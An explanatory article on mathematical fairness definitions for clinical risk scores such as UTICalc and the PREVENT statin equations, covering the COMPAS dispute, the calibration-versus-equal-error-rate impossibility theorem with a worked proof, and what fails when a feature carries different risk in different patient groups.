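# Fairness definitions for clinical risk scores and the assumption that a feature carries the same risk for every patient

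## What is a clinical risk score, and what do the fairness definitions ask of it?

A clinical risk score is a number that estimates how likely a patient is to have a disease, or to develop one within some period. Doctors use these scores to decide who needs a scan, who should start a drug and who gets a scarce hospital bed. Since a public dispute in 2016 over a risk score used in criminal courts, researchers have also asked whether clinical scores treat different groups of patients fairly, and they have borrowed several mathematical definitions of fairness from computer science. These definitions conflict with one another. Much of the theory behind them also rests on the simplifying assumption that two patients with the same recorded facts have the same risk, whatever group they belong to.

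### Building and using a score

The inputs of a score are its features, which are recorded facts such as age, blood pressure or smoking. X stands for all of a patient's features together. The score predicts the outcome, Y, which is 1 for a patient who has the disease or event and 0 for one who does not. To build a score, researchers fit a model to the records of many patients whose outcomes they already know, looking for the weights on the features that best reproduce those outcomes. Using these weights, the formula then turns a new patient's features into a probability, R.

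UTICalc is a simple risk score that estimates the probability that a feverish child under two has a urinary tract infection. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) describes its first version, from 2018. It used five yes-or-no features: age under twelve months, sex (with circumcision status), race, a fever above 39°C, and the absence of any other source of fever. The model was a logistic regression, which starts from a constant, adds the weight of each feature that is present, and converts the sum s into a probability with the formula R = 1/(1 + e^−s). If the probability was 2% or more, UTICalc recommended taking a urine sample by catheter, which is uncomfortable for a small child. A second model then added the laboratory findings, and UTICalc recommended starting antibiotics if the new probability was 5% or more.

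UTICalc is diagnostic because it estimates the chance that a child has an infection now. The scores used in prescribing statins are prognostic because they estimate the risk of a heart attack or stroke in the years ahead. American doctors can now use the PREVENT equations for this. According to *Cardiovascular Risk Assessment and Lipid-Lowering Therapy Recommendations in Primary Prevention*, the developers fitted the equations to 3,281,919 people aged 30 to 79 from 25 datasets, then checked them on 3,330,085 others. The features are age, sex, total and HDL cholesterol, systolic blood pressure, body mass index, kidney function, diabetes, smoking, and whether the patient already takes blood pressure drugs or statins. Unlike the older Pooled Cohort Equations, PREVENT does not use race.

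Doctors need a threshold to turn a risk score into a treatment decision. Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* summarises the thresholds in the American guideline of March 2026: doctors should start a statin when the ten-year risk is 5% or more, and may reasonably do so between 3% and 5% after talking it over with the patient. The choice of threshold is a judgement about benefit and harm. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, by Coots, Linn and colleagues, puts it at the point of indifference, where the expected harms of treatment equal the expected benefits, so only patients above it can expect to gain on balance. For statins, Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026), a pocket version of the guideline, cites randomised trials in which the benefit outweighed the potential harm from a ten-year event rate of 3% upwards.

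Modest changes in the formula or the threshold affect whether millions of people qualify for treatment. Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, estimated that replacing the old equations with PREVENT at the old threshold of 7.5% would cut the number of adults who take a statin or qualify for one by 10.4 million. Lowering the threshold to 5% would bring back about 7.4 million of them.

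### Counting right and wrong decisions

A threshold sorts patients into four groups, according to whether their score is above or below it and whether they have the outcome. In *Predictably unequal*, Paulus and Kent (2020) give an example with 100 patients, 20 of whom have the outcome. The test correctly classifies 80% of the patients with the outcome and 80% of those without it.

| | Outcome (Y = 1) | No outcome (Y = 0) | All |
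|---|---|---|---|
| Score at or above the threshold | 16 true positives | 16 false positives | 32 |
| Score below the threshold | 4 false negatives | 64 true negatives | 68 |
| All | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of the group that has the outcome, here 20 of 100, or 20%. The true positive rate, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of patients with the outcome whom the score flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the outcome whom the score flags, here 16 of 80, or 20%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, here 16 of 32, or 50%.

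The true and false positive rates are calculated within the columns of the table, which group patients by what eventually happened to them. The positive predictive value is calculated within a row, which groups patients by their score. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a statin knows the patient's row but not the column, which becomes known only later, for example when the patient has a heart attack. Most of the disagreement about fairness comes from whether one starts with the outcome or the score.

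### The definitions, and the complaint behind each

Let A stand for the patient's group, such as a sex or a self-reported race.

Calibration within groups looks forward from the score. Among patients of any one group with a score of 10%, 10% should have the outcome, and likewise for every other score:

P(Y=1 | R=r, A=a) = r, for every score r and every group a.

Suppose the score in the table took only two values, 50% for the 32 flagged patients and 6% for the other 68. It would be calibrated in this group, since 16 of the 32 and 4 of the 68 have the outcome. Calibration addresses the complaint that "my number is wrong for people like me". *Creating Fair Models of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk* (2018) cites findings that an earlier heart risk model overestimated the risk of female patients and underestimated that of Korean women. An overestimate exposes a patient to side effects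 unnecessarily, and an underestimate can lead to a preventable heart attack. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) gives another reason for calibration: if a score of 10% corresponds to different risks for women and men, a sensible user will start treating women and men with the same score differently. PREVENT seems to be well calibrated across groups. *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities* describes a check on more than 361,000 patients in which its calibration held across racial and ethnic groups.

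However, a score can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. If it gave all 100 patients in the table the same 20% risk, it would be perfectly calibrated but would not distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

Equal error rates, which computer scientists call equalized odds, look back from the outcome. At a given threshold t, the true positive rate and the false positive rate must each be the same in every group:

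P(R≥t | Y=1, A=a) is the same for every group a, and so is P(R≥t | Y=0, A=a).

Equalized odds addresses two complaints. Patients who fell ill after a reassuring score may complain that people like them are missed more often. Patients who stayed well but were given the catheter or the tablets may complain that people like them are more often treated unnecessarily. Equal opportunity, a weaker version, covers only the first complaint because it compares only true positive rates. Coots and colleagues give an example from lung cancer screening, using a risk model with a threshold of 2%. Among people who had lung cancer, the share below the threshold was 44% for Hispanic people, 28% for Asian people, 13% for White people and 10% for Black people. A Hispanic patient diagnosed late could cite these figures to support the first complaint.

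Balance for the positive class and balance for the negative class make the same two demands without a threshold. Patients with the outcome must have the same average score in every group, and so must patients without it:

E[R | Y=1, A=a] is the same for every group a, and so is E[R | Y=0, A=a].

With the two-valued score above, the 20 patients with the outcome have an average score of about 41%, and the other 80 about 15%. Balance requires every other group to have the same two averages. Kleinberg and colleagues treat these conditions as generalisations of equal false negative and false positive rates. They therefore cover a broader complaint, that patients who fell ill in one group had lower scores on average than those who fell ill in another, wherever the doctor sets the threshold.

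Demographic parity, or statistical parity, leaves the outcome out altogether. The share of patients above the threshold must be the same in every group:

P(R≥t | A=a) is the same for every group a.

Parity addresses the complaint "people like me get offered this less often". In the lung cancer data of Coots and colleagues, 74% of Black people, 62% of White people, 36% of Hispanic people and 35% of Asian people were above the screening threshold, which is far from parity. But the groups also differ in their lung cancer risk, and parity doesn't account for this because its definition doesn't include the outcome, Y. Kleinberg and colleagues think parity is often neither feasible nor desirable in risk assessment.

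Comparisons of this kind are still common in medicine. Diao and colleagues found that under the new 5% threshold, the share of adults who take or qualify for a statin falls by 4.3 percentage points among Black adults and 1.5 among White adults. This concerns them because Black Americans die of cardiovascular disease at higher rates and already get statins less often than guidelines advise. Whether the patients who no longer qualify have lost anything depends on which set of equations was better calibrated for them. Coots and colleagues point out that the old equations overestimated risk in every racial group.

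### The COMPAS dispute

The 2016 dispute was about COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe that rates criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. It began when the American news organisation ProPublica published *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which examined scores from Broward County, Florida, where judges used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica counted any score of 5 or more as higher risk and checked which defendants were arrested again within two years.

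| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not arrested again, but rated higher risk (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Arrested again, but rated low risk (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Rated higher risk and arrested again (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case on the first two rows, which show that the tool's mistakes disadvantaged Black defendants and favoured White ones, even though race was not one of its inputs. The developers replied that the tool was about equally well calibrated for both groups, so a given score meant much the same for a Black defendant as for a White one. ProPublica's own figure in the third row gives that reply some support.

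*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) showed that an error in assembling the dataset had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This affects the predictive values in the third row but makes little difference to the error rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands.

Both sides calculated correctly from the same table, but one grouped defendants by score and the other by outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues described the dispute this way and proved that no score can be calibrated within groups and balanced for both classes unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. In ProPublica's counts, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants.

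Kleinberg and colleagues had already named medical testing as a field where the same questions would arise, and others soon applied the definitions to it. *Creating Fair Models of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk* was an early attempt to use health records to build heart risk models with equal error rates. It succeeded, but with trade-offs that, according to the paper, needed to be weighed in a wider social and medical context. After the developers of UTICalc removed race from their model in 2022, Anderson and colleagues tested the new version for equal opportunity between Black children and other children and found an improvement.

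Fairness metrics have been slow to enter everyday practice. In *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 23 highly cited papers on cardiovascular risk and 22 on COVID-19, from a search that ended in November 2023. None of the papers evaluated a fairness metric, although comparisons of general accuracy between the sexes or races were fairly common. In *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025) now describe fairness reporting as a mandatory part of developing such a model and point to the reporting guideline TRIPOD+AI.

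### When patients want an accurate number, and when they want a high one

Defendants and patients want different things from a risk score, which matters for choosing among the fairness definitions. Every defendant wants a low COMPAS score, whether or not it is accurate, while a patient considering a statin wants an accurate score, as does her doctor. If her real risk is 1% but her score is 8%, she would take a drug for years with little benefit.

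Paulus and Kent call the first kind of decision polar and the second non-polar. Medicine has polar decisions too. When a score is used to ration something scarce, such as a donor organ or an intensive care bed, everyone wants to score high. When it is used to justify something coercive, such as an investigation for child abuse, involuntary commitment or quarantine, everyone wants to score low. Cardiology has both polar and non-polar decisions. The statin equations inform a non-polar decision, but hospitals use the American Heart Association's heart failure score to help decide whom to admit to intensive or specialty care, and a patient with a lower score can lose a place to someone else.

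Paulus and Kent argue that fairness in the strict sense arises only in polar decisions, because only those decisions involve competing claims between people. For non-polar decisions, they think the score only needs to be unbiased, meaning that faults in the data or the model do not make it worse for one group than for another. On this view, calibration within groups is the definition that matters for statins, while equal error rates or demographic parity matter when a score is used to allocate organs or restrict liberty. Coots and colleagues take much the same position on screening tests that are not in short supply. They write that differences in decision rates or error rates reveal little about whether such a test is fair.

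The argument is persuasive when a patient and doctor are deciding together about a cheap drug. It is harder to apply when one number has several uses, as Paulus and Kent acknowledge. Doctors use the same estimate of kidney function to set a drug dose, where the patient needs it to be accurate, and to place people on the transplant list, where a patient is better off looking sicker. A similar problem would arise with the PREVENT equations if an insurer paid for statins only above 5% risk. A patient at 4% who wanted the drug would then have a reason to want a higher score, even though the equations had not changed.

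## Why can a useful score rarely be both calibrated and equal in its errors?

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can be calibrated within groups and meet both balance conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Practical cases almost never meet either requirement, so we almost always have to choose between the fairness definitions.

Their medical example is a test that estimates the probability that someone carries a disease, where more women than men are carriers. Such a test must have at least one of three faults: its probabilities are too high or too low for one sex, average scores differ between male and female non-carriers, or average scores differ between male and female carriers. These limits apply however the probabilities are estimated, whether by a doctor's intuition or a computer model.

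The two exceptions are easy to verify. A perfect score gives 100% to every patient with the outcome and 0% to everyone else, which meets all three conditions. If the base rates are equal, giving every patient the base rate as a score also meets them, though that score is useless.

### The proof

Take a group of N patients, of whom m have the outcome. Call these m patients the cases. Let x be the average score of the non-cases and y the average score of the cases.

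The first step uses calibration, which means that one in ten patients with a score of 10% is a case. The scores of ten such patients add up to 1, which is also the number of cases among them. The same holds at every other score, so the scores of the whole group add up to the number of cases in it, m.

The second step splits that total. The N − m non-cases contribute (N − m)x and the m cases contribute my, so

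(N − m)x + my = m.

The third step uses balance, which requires x and y to be the same in both groups. One pair of numbers must therefore satisfy the equation for each group. Dividing by m and rearranging gives

y = 1 − ((N − m)/m)x.

This is a straight line that starts at x = 0, y = 1 and falls with a slope equal to the number of non-cases per case. With a base rate of 20% there are four non-cases per case, so the line is y = 1 − 4x. With a base rate of 30% it is y = 1 − 2.33x. Because the slopes differ, the lines meet only at x = 0, y = 1, so only that pair works for both groups. Scores cannot go below 0 or above 1, so this pair requires perfect prediction, with a score of exactly 0 for every non-case and exactly 1 for every case. If the base rates are equal, the two lines coincide and the conflict disappears.

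Kleinberg and colleagues also assume in their model that, once a patient's features are known, the patient's group gives no further information about risk, but these three steps do not use that assumption.

The lines also show the size of the trade-off for an imperfect score. Suppose a calibrated score averages 41% for cases and 15% for non-cases in the 20% group. In the 30% group, the non-cases must average 25% if the cases still average 41%, and the cases must average 66% if the non-cases still average 15%.

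No real score meets the conditions exactly, so Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version. Suppose all three conditions hold to within a relative error of ε. Then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or the cases in each group have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε), where

f(ε) = √ε · max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

This bound is loose. With an error of 1%, f(ε) is about 10.5 percentage points, so the approximate theorem does not restrict two groups with base rates of 3% and 8%, and many diseases are about that rare. The lines are more informative here. If the cases have the same average score in both groups, the non-cases in the 8% group must score 2.8 times as high on average as those in the 3% group.

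### The conflict at a threshold

Doctors act on thresholds, and at a threshold the conflict follows from simple algebra. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, linked the false positive rate (FPR) to the base rate p, the positive predictive value (PPV) and the false negative rate (FNR), which is the share of cases below the threshold:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

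The formula can be derived by counting patients in a group of N, of whom pN are cases. The score flags a share 1 − FNR of these cases, so there are pN(1 − FNR) true positives. Among flagged patients, a share PPV are cases and a share 1 − PPV are not, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true positive. The number of false positives is therefore pN(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the (1 − p)N non-cases gives the false positive rate, and N cancels.

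If two groups have different base rates but the same predictive value and the same false negative rate, their false positive rates must differ, unless the test produces no false positives.

Paulus and Kent give an example of a test on 100 patients with 20 cases, then add a second group of 100 patients with 30 cases. In the second group, the test can keep either the same error rates or the same risk for a given result, but not both. The table shows both options as whole numbers of patients.

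| | 20% base rate | 30% base rate, same error rates | 30% base rate, same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 32 | 38 | 54 |
| Cases flagged (true positive rate) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| Non-cases flagged (false positive rate) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 14 of 70 (20%) | 27 of 70 (39%) |
| Cases among flagged patients | 50% | 63% | 50% |
| Cases among the rest | 6% | 10% | 7% |

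When the error rates are equal, a positive result means a 50% risk in the first group and a 63% risk in the second. A doctor who reads a positive result as a 50% risk for everyone will underestimate the risk for patients in the second group. To lower that group's figure to 50%, the test has to flag 54 of those patients instead of 38, which raises their false positive rate from 20% to 39%.

The identity also explains most of the gap that ProPublica found in COMPAS. The base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. If the predictive values and false negative rates had been equal, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been 1.6 times the rate for White defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because the tool also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who were arrested again. Chouldechova also found a substantial gap at the higher cut-off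 preferred by some critics, who thought ProPublica had set the cut-off for "higher risk" too low.

### Why "rarely" and not "never"

Equal predictive value is a different condition from calibration. Predictive value is an average over everyone above the threshold, so two groups with calibrated scores can have different predictive values if the flagged patients in one group score further above it. Chouldechova's identity is therefore compatible with a calibrated score having equal error rates at one particular threshold, as a blog post, *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022), points out. The table above provides an example if patients in the first group get a score of 50% or 6%, and patients in the second get 63% or 10%. Each score is correct within its group, and at a threshold of 30%, both groups have a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive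 rate of 20%. Paulus and Kent overstate the conflict when they write that a well-calibrated model can never have equal error rates if outcome rates differ.

However, the match depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 55%, the score flags nobody in the first group but still flags 80% of the cases in the second. The score also fails balance, as the theorem implies it must, because the average score among cases is 41% in the first group and 52% in the second.

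A developer could try to close that last gap and keep the score calibrated, giving up only balance for non-cases. Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Fairness and Calibration* that calibration is compatible with a single constraint of this kind, but that no method of meeting it does better than randomising some of an existing model's predictions. In the example, the developer could pick about half of the second group at random and give them all a score of 30%, the group's base rate, whatever their features. Cases would then average 41% in both groups, but the patients picked would lose their individual risk estimates.

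Scores with many possible values usually have unequal error rates at any shared threshold. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a computed example of a calibrated score in two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. At a shared threshold of 50%, the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%, and the false negative rates are 28.2% and 52.6%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 30% brings its false positive rate to 26.9% and its false negative rate to 26.6%, close to the first group's rates. But a person with a 40% risk would then be above the threshold in the second group and below it in the first.

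### Correct risks can still give unequal error rates

A score's error rates can differ between groups even when every patient's estimated risk is exactly right, so a gap does not necessarily mean that the score is worse for one group. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) explain this through the risk distribution, which is how a group's members are spread between low and high risk. Together, the risk distribution and the threshold determine the group's error rates. Among 100 flagged patients who each have a 90% risk, about 10 will be false positives, compared with about 45 if each has a 55% risk.

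In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden describes a predictor that nobody could suspect of bias. People each receive a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then go at random to one of two rooms. The predictor uses the label as the score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. No other method could do better, and the predictor ignores the rooms. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

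| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Average score of those who got heads | 69% | 52% |
| Average score of those who got tails | 31% | 48% |

The score is calibrated in both rooms, but its error rates and predictive values differ between them, and it fails both balance conditions. This happens only because room B's coins have probabilities closer to 50%, so their outcomes are harder to predict. Equal base rates, which these rooms have, make it possible for some score to meet every condition, but they don't ensure that the most accurate score does.

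Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. The marginal patients, those right at the threshold, show whether doctors hold two groups to the same standard. If doctors start treatment at a 5% risk in one group and an 8% risk in the other, the standards differ. Error rates also count patients far from the threshold, so they change with the number of clear-cut cases in each group even when the standard is the same.

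*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. It estimated diabetes risk from age, body mass index and race or ethnicity, using survey data on 18,000 American adults. It then applied a single screening threshold of 1.5%, the level above which patients can expect to benefit. Among people with diabetes, the threshold missed 1.7% of White patients and fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients. These rates differed because 24% of White patients but only 7% of Asian patients had risks below 1.5%, which left fewer Asian patients with diabetes below the threshold.

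Making predictions worse can make error rates more equal. Corbett-Davies and Goel used the COMPAS data to estimate each defendant's risk of arrest for a violent offence. At a threshold of 25%, Black defendants had the higher false positive rate. The researchers then made the estimates for Black defendants less precise by merging people at low and high risk and giving them all the average. The false positive rates became equal only when the estimates for Black defendants were barely better than guessing. The chance that the score ranked a randomly chosen reoffender above a randomly chosen non-reoffender had fallen from 76% to 57%, compared with 50% for guessing.

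The false positive rate also depends on who is in the data. If a clinic starts scoring many more low-risk people, it adds non-cases who fall below the threshold, which lowers the false positive rate even though nothing has changed for the patients the clinic was already treating.

### Does fairness require either one?

The mathematics does not settle whether fairness requires calibration, equal error rates, both or neither. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that calibration concerns what to believe, while error rates concern how people are treated. If a high score means one thing for Black defendants and another for White defendants, a judge does not know what to believe about the person in court. But fairness is usually about how people are treated, so Hellman considers calibration ill-suited as a measure of it. She looks instead at the ratio of false positives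 to false negatives in each group. She does not think a difference in this ratio makes a tool unfair by itself, but she considers it a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the tool compounds an earlier injustice.

When a guideline ties treatment to a risk score, a mistaken belief about one group's risk leads to different treatment for that group, as *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) shows. Suppose a COMPAS score of 8 meant an 80% chance of rearrest for White defendants but only 60% for Black defendants, and judges detained everyone who scored 8 or above. At a score of 8, the chance of being detained unnecessarily would be 40% for a Black defendant and 20% for a White defendant. The effect is the same as openly setting a lower risk threshold for Black defendants. Likewise, a statin score that overestimated risk in one group would put patients in that group on the drug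 at a lower real risk than everyone else.

Long rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, and his main argument uses a teacher who grades two sections of a course. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, while section 2 has 10 that deserve an A and 20 that deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1, of which 2 are mistakes, and 20 Bs in section 2, of which 4 are mistakes, so 80% of the Bs are correct in each section. But the false positive rate, the share of A papers that get a B, is 10% in section 1 (2 of 20) and 40% in section 2 (4 of 10). Filbert, a student in section 2 who deserved an A and got a B, complains that his section is treated unfairly. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because the teacher would have graded his paper the same way there, so he can complain about a mistake but not about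 unfairness to his section.

This argument is persuasive as long as the same paper would get the same grade in either section. If the teacher took the section into account when grading, Filbert might well have reason to want to move. The argument therefore applies most directly to scores that ignore the patient's group.

His second argument is that moving a threshold only to equalise error rates means treating some patients who can expect to lose by it, or withholding treatment from some who can expect to gain. If H is the harm of treating someone who would have stayed well and B is the benefit of treating someone who would have fallen ill, treatment is worthwhile above a risk of H/(H + B). A threshold of 5% therefore means that the benefit is 19 times the harm. This threshold does not depend on the base rate. If unnecessary treatment does more harm in one group, that group should have a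 higher threshold because of the harm, whatever its error rate.

Equalizing error rates can harm the group that its advocates want to protect. Long imagines a city that gives money to defendants at high risk of rearrest. To equalize false positive rates, the city would have to set a higher threshold for Black defendants, so fewer of them would get the money. Similarly, in the diabetes example, equal false negative rates would mean screening Asian patients only above a 2.5% risk but White patients from 0.9%.

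The group with the higher base rate often has the higher false positive rate, but not always, although Long presents this as a rule. If room B's 40% coins were 38% coins, its base rate would fall to 49%, below room A's, but its false positive rate would still be higher, at 39% compared with 30% in room A.

Hedden goes further than Long, arguing that a perfectly fair predictor can violate every statistical criterion he considers except calibration, so none of the others is required for fairness. He thinks calibration probably is required, since a score that means different things in different groups seems to treat people differently because of their group. Several philosophers disagree. A reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute accepts that the other criteria are not necessary for every system, but argues that his case does not apply to most automated decision systems in use,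 for which some of those criteria may still be necessary. Hedden acknowledges that the rooms in his example, unlike races, have no history of oppression and do not influence which coins people get.

Calibration also has critics. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that people do not treat a lack of calibration as proof of unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and that algorithms should be judged the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes Hu's objection that an imperfect score can be calibrated for men and women, or for Black and White people, but not for every group to which a person belongs, so its meaning depends on which group one considers. The entry also describes a proposal by Lazar and Stone that relies on neither calibration nor equal error rates. They consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and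 its developers could improve it without unreasonably burdening others.

Even defenders of calibration do not think it is enough to make a score fair. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to turn away Black applicants, so it scores everyone only by neighbourhood and ignores income and credit history. If Black and White residents of each neighbourhood default equally often, the score is calibrated, yet the bank can use it to refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in poorer areas. A hospital that scored patients by postcode and ignored their blood pressure could unintentionally do similar harm.

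Hellman and Hedden reach different conclusions, but both accept that a gap in error rates can be evidence of unfairness and deny that the gap is itself the unfairness. The strength of that evidence depends on what else could explain the gap. The risk distributions explain the gap in the diabetes example and much of the gap in COMPAS, but Long thinks COMPAS probably has a real fault too. Judges want to know who will commit another crime, while the tool predicts who will be arrested, and police may arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct. A calibration check against arrest records would miss this fault because the records contain the same bias as the score.

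## What does it mean to assume that a feature carries the same risk for everyone, and what breaks if it does not?

The model of Kleinberg and colleagues describes each person by a feature vector, which is the complete list of that person's recorded facts. The two groups may differ in how common each vector is. But people with the same vector have the same probability of the outcome, whichever group they belong to:

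P(Y=1 | X, A) = P(Y=1 | X).

Assuming that a feature carries the same risk for everyone means assuming a shared feature-to-risk mapping, or shared mapping for short. If this assumption holds, groups can have different base rates only because their members have different features. Suppose that in both groups 30% of patients with a certain feature have a disease, compared with 5% of patients without it. If 200 of 1,000 patients in group 1 and 500 of 1,000 in group 2 have the feature, the base rates are 10% and 17.5%.

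If the feature carries the same risk in both groups, a score of 30% for patients with it and 5% for the rest is right in both, and the developer can compute it without knowing anyone's group. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that in their model, a score equal to the risk for each feature vector is always well calibrated, and no other calibrated score has a smaller total error. This offers some reassurance alongside the impossibility theorem, because a developer who leaves out race or sex and estimates the risks well gets calibration within every group. The error rates will usually still differ. At a threshold of 15%, the score in this example flags 60% of the cases in group 1 and 86% in group 2.

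### Splitting each feature vector in two

Kleinberg and colleagues argue in a footnote that the assumption does not make their model less general, because anyone can rewrite the data to satisfy it by replacing each feature vector with two copies, one for each group. For example, "aged 60, smoker" becomes "aged 60, smoker, group 1" and "aged 60, smoker, group 2". No vector then contains people from both groups, so people with the same vector trivially have the same risk.

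This defence of the impossibility theorem works because the theorem rules out every score that can be built on the relabelled vectors, including scores that ignore the group and so treat both copies alike. The defence is also unnecessary, because the three steps of the proof use only scores and outcomes. The longer, formal version of the proof does use one list of risks for both groups, but giving each group its own list leads to the same conclusion.

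Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, reach the theorem by another route that does not involve a shared mapping either. They assume only that the score is calibrated in the population as a whole, and prove that

imbalance + miscalibration = MSE × [P(A=1 | Y=1) − P(A=1 | Y=0)].

Imbalance adds up the gaps between the groups in the average scores of cases and of non-cases. Miscalibration adds up the gaps between the groups in how often patients with the same score have the outcome. Both sums give more weight to scores and outcomes with many patients from both groups. MSE, the mean squared error, is the average squared distance between score and outcome. If a score has neither imbalance nor miscalibration, the right-hand side must be zero, so either the predictions are perfect or the base rates are equal.

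The relabelling preserves much less of the reassuring result about calibration. A calibrated score still exists on the relabelled vectors, but it may give the two copies of a vector different numbers, in which case it depends on the patient's group. If the mapping from features to risk differs between groups, a developer who leaves group out of the score has no guarantee that it will be calibrated within each group.

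Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest reading the model as describing a finished risk tool, where X is the tool's output. If the tool is calibrated within groups, people with the same output have the same risk whatever their group, so the assumption holds. This reading helps someone adjusting a calibrated score, but not someone building a new score who does not yet know whether it is calibrated.

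Kleinberg and colleagues describe one process, much like diagnosis, that could produce their data. Each person starts with a hidden status, such as diseased or healthy, and then acquires features with probabilities that can depend on both the status and the group. They note that the shared mapping necessarily holds here if the two groups share no feature vectors. If the groups do share some, as men and women with the same symptoms do, the shared mapping will usually fail.

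The mapping also depends on which features are recorded. Suppose heavy smokers have a 20% risk of some disease and light smokers 5%, in both groups, but heavy smokers make up 80% of smokers in group 1 and 20% in group 2. If the record shows only whether a patient smokes, being a smoker means a 17% risk in group 1 and an 8% risk in group 2. Recording the amount smoked would restore the shared mapping. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) describes such differences as especially common in tabular data, because of missing variables and confounding. Most clinical risk scores use short tables of features, so they can have the same problem.

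### An example in which the assumption fails

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 patients, and 200 patients in each have a certain feature. The feature is a strong warning sign in group 1 but carries no information about risk in group 2. A recorded family history of colorectal cancer is a real case somewhat like this.

A developer who pools the groups finds 80 cases among the 400 patients with the feature and 120 among the 1,600 without it. The best score that ignores group is therefore 20% for patients with the feature and 7.5% for those without it.

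| | Patients | Cases | Real risk | Group-blind score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, with the feature | 200 | 60 | 30% | 20% |
| Group 1, without it | 800 | 40 | 5% | 7.5% |
| Group 2, with the feature | 200 | 20 | 10% | 20% |
| Group 2, without it | 800 | 80 | 10% | 7.5% |

The score is calibrated overall but wrong in every row. More data would not correct these errors, because the developer has already estimated the pooled risks exactly.

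Comparing each group's average score with its base rate would not reveal the problem, because both are 10% in both groups. Elzayn and Goldin's identity would also miss it. With equal base rates, the right-hand side is zero, and the errors on the left cancel because patients with a score of 20% have the disease more often in group 1, while those with a score of 7.5% have it more often in group 2. They warn that their sums are net figures, and that a regulator may care more about the largest gap or the sum of the absolute gaps.

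Each of the four errors leads to wrong decisions at some threshold. At a treatment threshold of 15%, doctors would treat the 200 patients in group 2 who have the feature, although their real risk is 10%. At 25%, they would fail to treat the 200 patients in group 1 who have the feature, although their real risk is 30%. At 8%, they would fail to treat the 800 patients in group 2 without the feature, and at 6% they would unnecessarily treat the 800 in group 1 without it.

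A group-blind score averages the risks in each group, weighted by each group's share of the patients with those features. Here the groups are equally large, so 20% is halfway between 30% and 10%. If group 1 made up nine-tenths of the patients, the scores would be 28% with the feature and 5.5% without it. These would be nearly right for group 1, but a patient in group 2 with the feature would get a score almost three times their actual risk. When the mapping differs between groups, scores therefore tend to be less accurate for a smaller group.

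Suppose the developer adds the group as an input. The group-aware score gives patients in group 1 either 30% or 5%, and gives everyone in group 2 10%, so each patient gets the correct risk. The table compares the two scores, using a threshold of 15% for the error rates.

| | Group-blind: group 1 | Group-blind: group 2 | Group-aware: group 1 | Group-aware: group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 60% | 20% | 60% | 0% |
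| False positive rate | 16% | 20% | 16% | 0% |
| Average score of cases | 15% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Average score of non-cases | 9.4% | 10% | 8.9% | 10% |

Correcting the score widens the gap in true positive rates from 40 to 60 percentage points, and the gap in false positive rates from about 4 to 16. Someone who judged the two scores by equal error rates would wrongly choose the group-blind one. The correction changes treatment only for the 200 patients in group 2 who have the feature. The group-blind score treats all of them, 20 cases and 180 non-cases. If 15% is the right threshold, treating a case does about 5.7 times as much good as treating a non-case does harm, so treating these 200 patients does as much net harm as about 67 unnecessary treatments.

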